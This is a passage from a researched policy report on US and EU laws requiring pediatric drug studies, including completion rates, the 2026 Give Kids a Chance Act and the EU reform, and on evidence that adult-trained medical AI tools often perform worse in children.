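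Fluvoxamine, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, shows why children's results should be split by age. Adolescents need higher doses than adults, but girls aged 8 to 11 need lower ones. A single average for everyone under 18 could have suggested that the adult dose was about right, when it was wrong for both groups.

Newborns gained much less. Only 22 drugs received essential information about newborns in those five years, three of them through the NIH program. The FDA concedes that BPCA and PREA have generally not led to much more research on diseases specific to newborns.

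It is hard to say how many of the 900 labels would have changed without the laws, because no comparable group of drugs was exempt and pediatric research was also growing for other reasons. But a large effect is plausible, since FDA's labeling rules of 1979 and 1994 had achieved so little. In recent years, the mandate appears to have done more than the incentive. A trade press report, PharmaNewsIntelligence's *64% of New Drug Indications Lacked Pediatric Prescribing Info*, cites an analysis that attributed only 9.5% of pediatric labeling additions from 2014 to 2018 strictly to BPCA.

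### How late the evidence arrives

The same article describes a *Health Affairs* study of all new drugs that FDA approved from 2002 to 2018. The study analyzed the 320 indications (approved uses of a drug) for which FDA had sought pediatric studies. The labeling included some pediatric information for 21.6% of these indications at approval and for 36% five years later.

By the end of 2018, companies had fulfilled about 35% of the requests under BPCA and 29% of those under PREA. These shares slightly understate how well companies complied, because they include studies of recently approved drugs that nobody could have finished by then. Fulfilled requests took a median of 6.7 years under BPCA and 4.1 years under PREA. The slower pace under BPCA is consistent with companies timing their studies to the end of a patent, but the study did not test that explanation.

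*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the problem of unfinished studies by counting only studies that were already due. The researchers began with the 552 novel drugs that FDA's drug center approved from 2011 to 2023. For 179 of these, PREA required the company to complete pediatric studies after approval. After removing 13 drugs that companies had since discontinued, the researchers followed 338 studies of 166 drugs to the end of 2024.

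By then, 222 of the studies had passed their original deadlines. Companies had completed 122 of them (55%), but only 54 (24%) on time. For 126 of the 222, FDA had moved the deadline or replaced the study with a later one, which added 2.9 years on average. The researchers also estimated how much companies should have finished by a given time after approval, and how much they had finished.

| Time since approval | Studies expected to be complete | Studies complete | Drugs expected to have all studies complete | Drugs with new pediatric labeling |
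|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 44.4% | 24.8% | 30.7% | 14.9% |
| 10 years | 92.0% | 59.5% | 90.4% | 52.8% |

Even the original schedules were slow. Companies and the FDA planned to complete the average study 5.6 years after the drug's approval, so a child who was six at approval would be about twelve by the time an on-schedule study ended.

Companies completed 71% of the simpler studies, which mainly measured how children's bodies handle the drug, but only 47% of those that tested whether it worked. The difference grew when the researchers adjusted for the type of drug, the ages of the children and other factors. Extrapolation therefore probably makes companies more likely to finish their studies in children, as well as saving money, because only the simpler kind of study remains when adult trials can establish that a drug works.

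The children's age made no clear difference to whether companies finished a study, which is surprising given how hard it is to recruit infants. But only 49 of the 222 studies included newborns, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The disease mattered more, with companies finishing 64% of the studies of drugs for infections and 40% of those for nervous system disorders.

Of the 117 drugs with studies due, 64 had new pediatric labeling by the end of 2024. Most worryingly, label changes reporting that studies had failed to show safety or effectiveness in children took an average of 8.3 years from the drug's approval, compared with 5.7 years for changes that approved a drug for children for the first time. Meanwhile, doctors went on prescribing without the information they most needed. Only seven drugs had labels reporting such failures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A company gains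 customers from a pediatric approval and may lose them from a warning, which could explain the longer delay, but so could the difficulty of the trials.

Other counts of PREA studies look worse than McGonigle and colleagues' 55%, mainly because of whom they include and the length of their follow-up. The oldest appeared in European Pharmaceutical Review.

| Source of the count | Drugs approved | Studies counted | Completed |
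|---|---|---|---|
| European Pharmaceutical Review | 2007–2014 | All 222 required | 34% by December 2017 |
| PharmaNewsIntelligence | 2002–2018 | All required | 29% by December 2018 |
| Craven | 2015–2021 | All 256 required | 28% after a median of 5.6 years |
| McGonigle and colleagues | 2011–2023 | The 222 already due | 55% after a median of 9.1 years |

Estimates that use the same method agree closely. McGonigle and colleagues estimate that companies complete 25% of required studies within five years of approval, and an earlier analysis of drugs approved from 2007 to 2014 found 27%. There is no sign that companies have become faster at completing them.

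All these counts leave out drugs whose makers finished their pediatric studies before approval, so they make PREA look somewhat less effective than it is. But they also treat a study as complete when the company submits its report, and public records seldom show how good the study was. Doctors may not see the details either, since only 45% of the completed studies in the European Pharmaceutical Review count had results published in a journal.

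### Why deadlines slipped

Before approval, the FDA can refuse to let a company sell its drug, and few companies will withhold pediatric data if doing so keeps the drug off the market. Deferring pediatric studies until after approval gives up this leverage, and children become harder to enroll once the drug is on sale. Regulators would lose the same leverage over medical AI if developers could deploy a product on the promise of providing children's results later.

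FDA then had few ways to press a company that fell behind. It could send a letter of noncompliance and publish it, but only after the final deadline had passed, even if it had known for years that the trial was in trouble. A company could also avoid the letter by obtaining an extension. From January 2015 to June 2020, FDA granted 299 of the 436 extension requests it decided, or 69%. It turned down the other 31%, compared with only 14% in the preceding three years. A drug with overdue studies could count as misbranded, which is normally a serious offense. But PREA barred FDA from fining the company or withdrawing the drug, since withdrawal would deprive adult patients of it because of the company's delay.

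The FDA sometimes dropped its requirement for pediatric studies. In 2015, it required two when it approved rolapitant, a drug for nausea caused by chemotherapy. It changed the required studies in 2019 and released the company from them in 2020 without publishing a reason. The FDA may have had a good reason, but a pediatrician cannot tell whether the drug looked unsafe, too few children enrolled or the company lost interest. The pediatric disclaimer on old drug labels left doctors with the same problem.

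### What Congress changed in 2026

Bills to let the FDA fine companies failed in 2023 and 2024. Congress gave the agency that power through the Give Kids a Chance Act, named after Mikaela Naylon, which it attached to a large spending bill. President Trump signed it on February 3, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Michael McCaul's *President Trump Signs McCaul's Give Kids A Chance Act Into Law* (2026).

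FDA can now seek penalties, including fines, when a company misses its obligations under PREA through "a lack of due diligence". It must first send a letter, give the company 45 days to respond and consider the response. It still cannot withdraw the drug, and it cannot penalize a company for a drug that is no longer on sale. The House-passed bill limited penalties to failures at least 180 days after enactment, which would mean from early August 2026. FDA must also tell Congress about the penalties it imposes, according to *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act*, a summary by the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck.

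How much this will speed up the studies depends on why they are late, which public records do not show. FDA's explanations for extensions are vague, such as "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management". A fine may speed up a company that has put off hiring staff or opening trial sites, but it will not help one that has searched diligently for eligible four-year-olds and found too few. The law rightly exempts that company from fines. Companies may also find it easy to document diligence, so much will depend on how strictly FDA interprets the term.

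The act also extends the cancer provision. Doctors usually treat childhood cancers with several drugs at once, but the 2017 law covered only studies of the new drug by itself. For applications submitted from February 2029, FDA will be able to require companies to study the new drug in combination with certain approved drugs. The act also revives a separate reward for developing drugs for rare childhood diseases. This reward had lapsed in December 2024 and now runs to September 2029. The company receives a voucher, which it can use to get a faster FDA review of another drug or sell to another company.

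Congress kept the orphan exemption, with its existing exception for cancer, although FDA had put removing the exemption first among the improvements it suggested in its report to Congress. Liu and colleagues counted 124 new drugs that the exemption excused from pediatric studies, more than the 97 whose makers still owed studies after approval. Fines cannot speed up pediatric studies of the exempt drugs because the law never required those studies.

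## What did Europe's paediatric investigation plans achieve?

The European Union combined an incentive and a mandate in one law and, unlike the US Congress, did not exempt drugs for rare diseases. Under the Paediatric Regulation (Regulation 1901/2006), in force since January 2007, a company must agree a paediatric investigation plan (PIP) with the EU regulator while it is still testing the drug in adults. A company that completes the plan can earn extra protection from competitors. In its first ten years, the law helped bring many new medicines to children, but mainly for diseases that adults also have.

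### From the plan to the product information

Every application to sell a new medicine must include the results of the studies in an agreed plan, unless the company has a waiver or a deferral, according to *Paediatric investigation plans*, a guide from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The same applies when a company wants to add a new use, form or route of administration to an authorized medicine.

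The plan lists the studies, their timing and the ages they will cover, from birth up to 18. It also deals with the drug's form and strength, since small children may need a liquid or a weaker tablet. According to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026), a full plan is due after the pharmacokinetic studies in adults, which measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug. At that stage, the company usually does not know whether the drug works in anyone.

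The Paediatric Committee, a group of experts within EMA, determines which studies the company must carry out. It can waive them for some or all ages on any of these grounds:

- The drug is likely to be ineffective or unsafe in children.
- It offers children no significant benefit over existing treatments.
- The disease occurs only in adults.

The committee can also defer studies, for much the same reasons as the FDA. When the company applies to sell the drug, regulators check that it has done everything the plan required by then. If it has not, they can block the drug's authorization for adults.

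The main reward is a six-month extension of the supplementary protection certificate, which gives a company up to five more years of patent-like protection to make up for time the drug spent in testing and review. As in the United States, the company earns the six months even if the drug fails in children. Unlike a US company, which earns them only for studies that FDA has requested under BPCA, an EU company can earn them for studies the law requires.

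A hypothetical arthritis drug illustrates the steps. In year 1, the company finishes its first studies in adults and proposes a plan. The committee waives studies in babies under one, who almost never get the disease. It asks for a liquid form for toddlers, a dosing study in teenagers and a trial of whether the drug works in children aged 1 to 17. It defers the trial until the adult results are in. In year 6, the company applies to sell the drug for adults. Regulators check that the liquid form and the dosing study are finished, and authorize the drug in year 7. The children's trial ends in year 11, and its results go into the official product information whether the drug worked or not.

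Suppose the certificate expires in year 18. A company must apply for the extension two years before that, so this one has until year 16 and meets the deadline easily. If the trial had lasted until year 17, the company would have done all the work and received no extension. The deadline therefore gives it a reason to finish on time, at least if the drug sells well.

The reward for rare-disease drugs is two more years of market exclusivity on top of the usual ten. Only seven products had received it by 2017. Some companies gave up a drug's orphan status to get the six-month certificate extension instead, because the certificate protects all of a drug's uses, while orphan exclusivity protects only its use for the rare disease.

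### The first ten years

More than 260 new medicines for children, including new uses of existing drugs, were authorized between 2007 and 2016, according to the European Commission's official ten-year review, *State of Paediatric Medicines in the EU* (2017). The Commission links most of them to the law's requirements. It also found that places with pediatric drug laws authorize significantly more new medicines for children than places without such laws.

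The European Parliament's *Medicinal products for paediatric use* (2017), a summary of the review, goes further and says that the increase would not have happened without specific legislation. That is probably right for many of the drugs, but the EU law was not the only cause. Many of the companies it covered also sold in the United States, where they had to study some of the same drugs in children anyway.

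The number of agreed plans passed 1,000 in 2017, but companies had completed only 131 by the end of 2016. Developing a medicine can take ten years and many plans were only a few years old, so the unfinished 87% had not necessarily failed. Companies completed over 60% of the 131 from 2014 to 2016, or roughly 26 a year, compared with about 7 a year in the previous seven years. Unlike McGonigle and colleagues' US figures, these totals do not show how many plans had missed their deadlines.

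Doctors and patients noticed a much smaller change than one might expect from 260 new medicines. In a survey for the review, most respondents estimated that the number of medicines available for children had risen by 5% to 10%. These estimates are opinions, so they do not contradict the official count. An authorization might also make little difference in practice, because national health systems have to decide whether to pay for the drug, companies often launch it in some countries years before others, and doctors may keep prescribing what they know. Of the respondents, 58% said that doctors were increasingly prescribing medicines for children as authorized.

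The law has two rules to discourage slow launches. A company must put a drug on the market within two years of the drug being approved for children, and it gets the six-month extension only if the drug is authorized in every member state. Neither rule requires health systems to pay for the drug or doctors to prescribe it.

### Deferrals that lasted too long

Nearly all plans for new medicines that started from an adult product deferred at least one study or other measure. The European Commission found no evidence that the pediatric requirements had delayed drugs for adults, which had been a serious worry. The deferrals are probably a large part of the reason, because they allowed the children's studies to come later.

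Some deferrals were very long, which made it harder to recruit children, as in the United States. A company with a long deferral can also lose its reward, because the drug's protection can't be extended if it ends before the studies do.

Some delays began when a company submitted its plan late and then needed a deferral because too little time remained. Late submissions were becoming less common by 2017 but still made up 10% to 20% of the total. The European Commission and EMA agreed an action plan in 2018 to improve how the law worked, and by the end of 2020 they had issued recommendations for completing PIPs on time.

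### Plans that follow the adult market

A company normally starts a PIP because it is developing a drug for adults, so the drugs that children get depend on which adult diseases companies find profitable. This worked well for rheumatology, where children had previously been neglected and many new treatments for them became available. It also worked for infectious diseases, which tied with rheumatology for the largest share of completed plans, at 14% each.

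Type 2 diabetes is an example of the opposite problem. It has become common in adults since the 1980s, and companies responded with many new drugs, each of which needed a plan. But the disease is still relatively rare in children, so there may not be enough patients for all the trials, and children would have been better served if fewer drugs had been tested properly.

The Paediatric Committee could not choose the most promising drugs for children because it has to agree the plans before the trial results it would need exist. Companies could pool their patients in joint trials, but are reluctant to do so with drugs that might become bestsellers in adults.

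Children fared worst with diseases that only they get, or that differ biologically from the adult form. Critics most often cite cancer, the leading cause of death by disease in children past infancy. About a quarter of all medicines in late development in 2017 were cancer drugs, yet the most commonly used medicines for some childhood cancers dated from the 1990s.

The waiver for adult-only diseases explains part of this. Childhood cancers often arise in different organs from adult ones, so regulators treat them as different diseases even when they share a biological cause. A company with a lung cancer drug could therefore obtain a waiver even if the drug blocked a protein that also drives a childhood brain tumor, as was the case under PREA's original rules.

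In 2015, the EMA narrowed the waivers that had covered whole classes of products. A company that still wanted a waiver had to apply for one for its specific drug and discuss that drug's potential in children. Some companies also agreed to cancer studies they could have avoided. By 2017, there were 68 agreed plans for cancer drugs, and companies had completed seven development programs, including treatments for leukemia and high-grade glioma, a brain tumor.

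The European Commission was wary of going further by requiring companies to study any drug whose mechanism might matter to children. It warned that companies would find it harder to predict what a plan would require, and that some might reconsider developing the drug at all. Six years later, it proposed a reform that included such a requirement.

### Old drugs, again

The law created a separate licence, the paediatric use marketing authorisation (PUMA), for drugs that had lost their patents. A company that studied an old drug in children and obtained a PUMA got ten years of protection from generic copies of its product. The EU also funded research on such drugs for several years.

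By the time of the ten-year review, regulators had granted three paediatric-use marketing authorisations (PUMAs). Companies had agreed more than 20 plans aimed at getting one, but the Commission was unsure how many would lead to a product.

The protection covers the new pediatric product but does not stop doctors from prescribing older, cheaper versions of the same drug off-label, or pharmacists from substituting them. Health systems are also reluctant to pay a high price for a familiar substance. A company might develop a liquid that allows accurate dosing for infants and still lose most of its sales to crushed adult tablets. The United States instead uses public money to pay for pediatric studies of older drugs.

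### What the plans cost

A study for the Commission looked at 85 plans and put the average research cost at €18.9 million per plan, which paid for about three clinical studies. Preparing and amending the paperwork added about €720,000. The study estimated that the law cost the whole industry €2.1 billion a year.

The researchers also examined eight medicines that had received the six-month extension and then lost their protection. The extensions were worth €926 million in total, an average of €116 million each, or about six times the average cost of a plan. This comparison overstates the typical reward, because a few bestsellers brought in much of the money and companies may have started with the drugs for which an extension would pay best. Only 55% of completed plans had earned any reward.

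The researchers used a model that put a money value on better treatment of children. Only two of the eight medicines had benefits over ten years that clearly exceeded the cost of higher prices. The others did worse, especially those whose studies did not lead to a new use in children. Learning that doctors should not give a drug to children counts for little in such a model.

The Commission nevertheless concluded that the law was worth its cost. It estimated that €2.1 billion of paediatric research would return around €6 billion to society after ten years, partly through further investment and jobs. But the €2.1 billion is a year's spending by the whole industry, and the Commission compared it with the value of extensions for only eight medicines, so the comparison is weak.

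Its later evaluation, which also covered the law on orphan drugs, came to a similar conclusion. EMA's *Paediatric Regulation* summarizes the evaluation as finding that the paediatric law's benefits for children appear to outweigh its costs to industry and society, but that the law has not done enough where children's needs are greatest and has made health care more expensive.

### What changes in 2028

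The EU has now rewritten these rules as part of a wider reform of its drug laws. EU governments adopted the reform in late September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026). Parliament gave final approval on November 25, and the EU published the reform on December 3 as Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649. Both enter into force on December 23, 2026, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for pediatric research. Until then, companies must follow the 2006 law.

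The details below come from the Council of the European Union's final compromise text, *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), and a presentation by the Commission's health department (DG SANTE), *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026).

| | 2006 law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| When the plan is due | After pharmacokinetic studies in adults | Before trials of safety and efficacy begin |
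| What the first version contains | The full plan | An outline, in some cases |
| Drug for an adult-only disease | Company can get a waiver | No waiver if the drug's mechanism matters to a childhood disease in the same therapeutic area |
| Length of a deferral | No fixed limit | Five years, with a possible extension |
| Reward for orphan drugs | Two more years of market exclusivity | Six more months on the certificate |
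| Who handles the plan | Paediatric Committee | EMA, with advice from its main medicines committee and working parties |

The two due dates usually fall at about the same stage of development. The stepwise plan is a bigger change. A company with a new substance that works in a new way can first submit what it knows, with dates for the updates and the complete plan. This should help small companies, which may look late under the 2006 law if they cannot yet fill in a full plan. It also means EMA will agree to some plans before it has seen all the studies in them.

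The duty based on a drug's mechanism addresses the main weakness of the old law. The company with the lung cancer drug could no longer rely on children not getting lung cancer, because the brain tumor is in the same therapeutic area. It also could not avoid the duty by showing that the drug offers children no significant benefit for the original disease. But the duty would not apply if a cancer drug's mechanism mattered only to a childhood immune disorder. The US has had a similar rule for cancer since 2020. The European rule covers every field of medicine but will take effect eight years later.

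The strength of evidence required about a mechanism matters because a protein may be present in a childhood tumor without driving it, and a plan based on such a weak link would expose children to trials needlessly. EMA has been working on this question for cancer first, and consulted until June 2026 on what laboratory and other early evidence should justify developing a cancer drug for children, according to Sheean's *Mechanism of action-based PIPs in paediatric oncology and beyond*. Other fields have less experience to draw on.

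Despite the five-year limit on deferrals, a company could still take ten years, because an extension can last as long as the original deferral. EMA must also grant a deferral whenever studies in adults should come first or studies in children will take longer than studies in adults, and most drugs meet at least one of these conditions.

Companies that abandon a plan will have to notify EMA at least six months ahead and give their reasons, which the agency will publish. Another company or a university could then decide whether to continue the work. The published reasons would also spare doctors the kind of uncertainty that arose in the US when FDA dropped the required studies of rolapitant without publishing a reason.

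The reform does less for old drugs. It keeps the special authorization, but the protection will follow the standard periods for new medicines, which start at nine years instead of ten. EPTRI welcomes the duty based on a drug's mechanism and the new opportunities for nonprofit groups to find new uses for existing medicines. It regrets the lack of dedicated funding for pediatric research and worries that EMA will lose permanent pediatric expertise, since its new structure has no Paediatric Committee.

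### Planning for children before the adult drug is finished

US companies must also send FDA a pediatric study plan before they apply to sell a drug, but PREA normally requires it only after mid-stage trials in adults. The EU plan is due before those trials, often years before the adult product is finished. The company therefore still has time to develop a form that small children can swallow, and it knows what the pediatric studies will involve before it commits to the most expensive adult trials.

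Agreeing the plan early establishes what the company must do, but doesn't ensure that the company does it on time. If regulators defer the work past the adult authorization, they lose the same leverage as they do under PREA. For medical AI, an equally early plan would have to come before the developer collects its training data, while the developer can still include children's records.

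## How differently does medical AI perform in children and adults?

Including children from the start of an AI project is worth the effort only if tools built on adults do worse in children. In medical imaging, the most studied area, they usually do. Laborie and colleagues screened 5,642 abstracts for the scoping review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* and found 20 studies that had run adult-trained tools on children's images without retraining them. Eighteen reported worse results in children, with the largest gaps at age two and under. But the gap varies widely between tasks, and a few tools did almost as well in children as in adults.

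### How much the imaging studies can prove

The 20 studies provide less evidence than 20 independent studies would. Laborie and colleagues count 16 separate groups of children, because some research teams used the same group for two or three papers, but the details they give of each study point to more overlap. Both pneumonia studies used the same 5,856 x-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, two studies of CT scans drew on the same public collection of 359 scans, and two studies of lung outlines apparently shared 161 x-rays. There are therefore probably closer to 13 separate groups, and about half of them came from a single hospital.

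Many of the studies tested no adults and took the adult figure from an earlier paper or from the vendor. Those adult tests may have used different patients, scanners and definitions of disease. Most AI tools also lose some accuracy at hospitals that did not supply their training data, whatever the patients' ages. If a tool scores 95% on adults at one hospital and 85% on children at another, some of the ten-point gap may come from the change of hospital.

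Even the count of 18 studies with worse results looks a little high. One of them tested SLANT, a tool that outlines regions of the brain. SLANT's Dice score was 0.82 in young children, compared with 0.72 to 0.76 in adults. The test included only about six children, so it does not prove that SLANT works better in them, but it does not show a decline either. In another of the 18, software that detects spinal fractures had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in children, both within the ranges reported for adults.

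A second review, described in *How are adult-trained radiology AI models faring in pediatrics?* (Carey, 2025), reached much the same conclusion. Rachel Ivy of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and colleagues found 15 eligible studies, in which only two models performed similarly in children and adults. Both models outlined organs on CT scans. The two reviews searched the same small literature, so the second adds little independent support.

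### Outlines of organs

The effect of age is clearest for tools that outline organs. A 2015 study tested lung-outlining software on chest x-rays from three age groups.

| Patients | Children's x-rays | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | | 0.95 |
| 11 to 17 years | 42 | 0.94 |
| 2 to 10 years | 67 | 0.83 |
| Under 2 years | 52 | 0.37 |

The software worked almost as well in teenagers as in adults but was useless in infants. The average for all 161 children, about 0.71, does not show this difference.

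CT scans show a similar pattern. One model scored 0.80 to 0.92 in adults, depending on the organ, but 0.07 to 0.65 in children aged two and under. TotalSegmentator, a widely used tool, averaged 0.81 in adults and 0.73 in 359 children. Its scores fell much further for some organs, by 40% to 49% for the adrenal glands and 30% for the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Scores fell most in children under five.

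Part of this comes from the Dice score itself, which falls more for the same error when the organ is smaller. Suppose a tool draws a square organ the right size but two pixels too far to the left. The Dice score is 0.9 if the organ is 20 pixels wide, but 0.8 if it is 10 pixels wide. This effect is far too small to explain a score of 0.07.

One of the two exceptions in the Laborie review is a commercial tool that outlines the organs radiotherapy should spare in the head and neck. Researchers tested it on adults and on 26 children at the same center, so differences between hospitals could not distort the comparison. They found no significant difference between its outlines for children and for adults. When patients lay face down or turned to one side, the tool failed in both groups, with Dice scores as low as 0 to 0.1 for some organs. With only 26 children, the study could have missed a moderate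 difference, especially among the youngest.

### Lung nodules

Finding a small abnormality is harder than outlining an organ, and AI performed much worse at it in children than in adults. Lung nodules are small spots on a CT scan that can be the first sign that a cancer has spread. *Pediatric pulmonary nodules*, a review, notes that the lungs are among the most common places for childhood cancers to spread, and reports no known nodule detector trained on children's scans.

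Hardie and colleagues (2023) tested two nodule detectors trained on adult scans, using scans from 59 patients aged 4 to 17 who had cancer or suspected cancer. Radiologists had marked 288 nodules between 3 and 30 millimeters across. FlyerScan, the older type, uses image features that engineers chose, while MONAI uses deep learning, which learns the features from the training scans.

| Detector | Sensitivity in adults | Sensitivity in children | Change |
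|---|---|---|---|
| FlyerScan | 83.9% | 68.4% | −15.5 points |
| MONAI | 95.5% | 53.1% | −42.4 points |

MONAI was clearly better than the other detector in adults but worse in children. A children's hospital that relied on the adult results would therefore have chosen the detector that performed worse in children.

The children's nodules averaged 5.4 millimeters across and the adults' 11.0, and the researchers attributed the performance gap to this difference in size. The study therefore cannot show whether MONAI would miss more nodules in a child than in an adult whose nodules were equally small. That matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, but less to a doctor, because these children's nodules were in fact small.

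A commercial detector from Siemens did worse still in 30 patients aged 12 to 18. It found 39% of their nodules on scans with 1-millimeter slices and 26% with 3-millimeter slices, whereas studies in adults report 68% to 100%. Its sensitivity rose to 68% and 49% when the researchers counted only nodules large enough to meet the software's specifications, so much of the shortfall came from nodules it was not designed to find. Pediatric radiologists would still want to know that it missed most of the nodules in these patients.

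Radiation dose may matter too, since hospitals try to keep it low for children. Hardie's group later ran FlyerScan and MONAI on standard and low-dose scans of 73 patients with an average age of 14.7 years. Both detectors found fewer of the small nodules at the low dose, according to HealthDay's *Sensitivity Reduced on Low-Dose Pediatric CT Scans for Small Lung Nodules* (2024). Simulated dose reductions made no significant difference to the Siemens detector, but it found only 24% to 27% of nodules at any dose in that experiment, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

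### Spinal fractures

Three studies from one research group tested semi-automated programs that find fractures in children's vertebrae by measuring their shape. Many of the children had brittle bones or other conditions that weaken the skeleton. In the first study, of 137 children aged 5 to 15, the program SpineAnalyzer found 18% of fractures (95% confidence interval 14% to 22%), whereas earlier studies in adults had reported up to 94%. Its specificity in children was 97%, so it rarely reported a fracture that wasn't there.

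A second program, AVERT, takes 33 measurement points on each vertebra instead of six. It found 36% to 41% of fractures in a study of 50 children and 80% in a later study of 420. The later study used a different method for deciding what counted as a fracture and a different mix of patients and images, any of which could have changed the result. Even in the later study, AVERT found only 46% of mild fractures. A hospital that relied on only one of these papers could badly misjudge how well AVERT works in children.

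### Pneumonia

The declines for pneumonia were smaller. An adult-trained network had an AUC of 0.95 in adults and 0.82 on the Guangzhou x-rays, which came from children aged one to five. When comparing a sick patient with a healthy one, it rated the healthy patient as more likely to have pneumonia in about 5% of adult pairs and 18% of child pairs. The researchers still considered it useful for children.

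An open-source model scored only 0.74 on the same x-rays. Less than 5% of its training images came from children. Models trained on children's images scored between 0.91 and 0.99. Some of those models may have been trained on other x-rays from the same hospital, which would inflate their scores. Still, the high scores suggest that the x-rays were not unusually hard to read, so the other two models probably did poorly because their training data did not match these x-rays.

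### One chest x-ray product, tested twice

The most informative studies of an authorized product tested Lunit INSIGHT, South Korean software that checks chest x-rays for several kinds of abnormality. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 2,273 x-rays of patients aged 18 and under. The version tested was certified in Europe, and its maker intended it for people aged 19 and over.

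Overall accuracy in children was 87.5%, compared with the 97% to 99% that the vendor reported for adults. Only 347 of the x-rays (15.3%) showed an abnormality, so a program that called every x-ray normal would have been right 84.7% of the time. A more informative measure is sensitivity, the share of abnormal x-rays in which the software correctly identified an abnormality, which was 67.2%.

The researchers then repeated the analysis without cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), because doctors use different criteria for it in young children. The software was wrong about 238 x-rays, 81.5% of them from children aged two and under. It misread about one in four x-rays in this age group and one in 33 among older children. When the researchers also excluded the youngest children, accuracy rose to 96.9%, close to the vendor's figure for adults. Sensitivity rose to 86.4%, so the software still missed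 about one abnormal x-ray in seven.

These results may somewhat overstate the software's performance. The radiologist whose reading served as the correct answer could see the software's output while deciding, which tends to bring the two into agreement. The researchers also didn't test the software on adult x-rays themselves.

*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first problem. A radiologist read the x-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg, Germany, independently of the software's output. By then, Lunit's European authorization covered patients from age 14. At least one author is affiliated with Lunit, but according to the paper, the company had no part in the study's design or analysis.

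The software reached an AUC of 0.94, and Agarwal and colleagues called its performance clinically acceptable. The table shows both studies' results at the adult operating point.

| Study | Children | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 0 to 18 years, all findings | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Shin and colleagues | Over 2 years, without cardiomegaly | 86.4% | 97.9% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2 to 6 years | 88.1% | 74.0% |
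| Agarwal and colleagues | 7 to 14 years | 86.2% | 90.3% |

In Freiburg, the software caught about the same share of abnormal x-rays in younger and older children, but it raised false alarms on 26% of the younger children's normal x-rays and 10% of the older children's. That could be acceptable in a hospital if a radiologist checks every image. It would be a bigger problem in a clinic without a radiologist, where a false alarm might lead to antibiotics or another x-ray.

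Averages over several diseases can also hide a dangerous failure in one of them. A later Korean study of the same product reported AUCs between 0.97 and 1.00 for four conditions in children, but at the adult operating point the software found only half of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases in the youngest children. A developer could truthfully quote any of these figures, or the 98.5% of pneumothoraxes that the software found among children of all ages in Shin and colleagues' earlier study.

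### Thyroid nodules and coeliac disease

Two AI models for judging whether a thyroid nodule is cancerous gave very different results in young patients. The earlier one, from Duke University, was tested on ultrasound images of 139 patients aged 21 and under. It flagged 49 of 56 cancers, a sensitivity of 87.5%, close to its 87% in adults. But it correctly classified only 30 of 83 benign nodules as benign, a specificity of 36%, compared with 52% in adults. The adult figures come from just 99 nodules, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

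Whether this makes the model unsuitable for children depends on whether false alarms or missed cancers are worse. Radiologists who assessed the same young patients' nodules correctly cleared about 80% of the benign ones, many more than the model did, but caught only 58% of the cancers. In adults, doctors want high specificity to avoid unnecessary biopsies. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the model's developers argue that sensitivity should come first in children because a small cancer has many more years to grow or spread. By that standard, the model did better than the radiologists.

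The newer model, a commercial product called AI-Thyroid, is the other exception in the Laborie review. In 128 children at two hospitals, one in South Korea and one in the United States, its AUC ranged from 0.913 to 0.929, compared with 0.922 to 0.938 in earlier adult studies. Its specificity was between 80% and 92%. Performance held up even though 41% of the nodules were cancerous at one hospital and 18% at the other. The performance gap between the two thyroid models was far larger than either model's gap between adults and young patients. But most of the patients in both studies were teenagers, so the results provide little evidence about younger children.

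The best evidence that an adult-trained model can work in children comes from outside radiology. In coeliac disease, gluten provokes an immune reaction that damages the small intestine, and pathologists often confirm the diagnosis by examining a biopsy under a microscope. In *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026) trained a model on biopsies from 8,421 adults at five British hospitals. They then tested it on 708 consecutive children, including 86 with the disease, at two other hospitals. They also tested adults from unfamiliar hospitals, by repeatedly training the model without one of the five hospitals and testing it on that hospital's patients.

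| Measure | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Sensitivity | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| Specificity | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Patients with a high-confidence result | 85.0% | 66.0% |

The AUCs for children and adults are practically identical and do not reveal the difference in sensitivity. At the chosen operating point, the model missed 17 of the 86 affected children, whereas at the adult rate it would have missed about 9. By a simple comparison of the two percentages, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

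Jaeckle and colleagues intend doctors to use the model's probability rather than a simple yes or no, and they treat anything from 10% up to 65% as an intermediate result that needs more thought. Outside that range, the model missed none of the affected children, but the confidence intervals imply that about 29 of the 86 affected children fell within it, leaving about a third of these cases for a pathologist to settle. The 467 high-confidence results also contained no errors, but only about 12 of those children had coeliac disease.

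Sensitivity in this study was highest in the youngest children, at 90% for ages 1 to 5, compared with 77% for ages 6 to 10 and 80% for ages 11 to 17, although the youngest group included only ten affected children. The researchers acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of age, because the children's biopsies came from different hospitals and some were imaged on a different scanner. Three of the researchers hold shares in Lyzeum, a Cambridge company with which the lead author is affiliated. Even so, the study is stronger than most of those that found big declines, because it is large, its patients were consecutive and its operating point was fixed in advance.

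### Risk predictors

Far fewer studies compare how well models that predict risk from medical records perform in children and adults. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that uses ambulance records to sort emergency patients in Germany by urgency. It compared results for patients under 18 with results for the whole test set, which included them.

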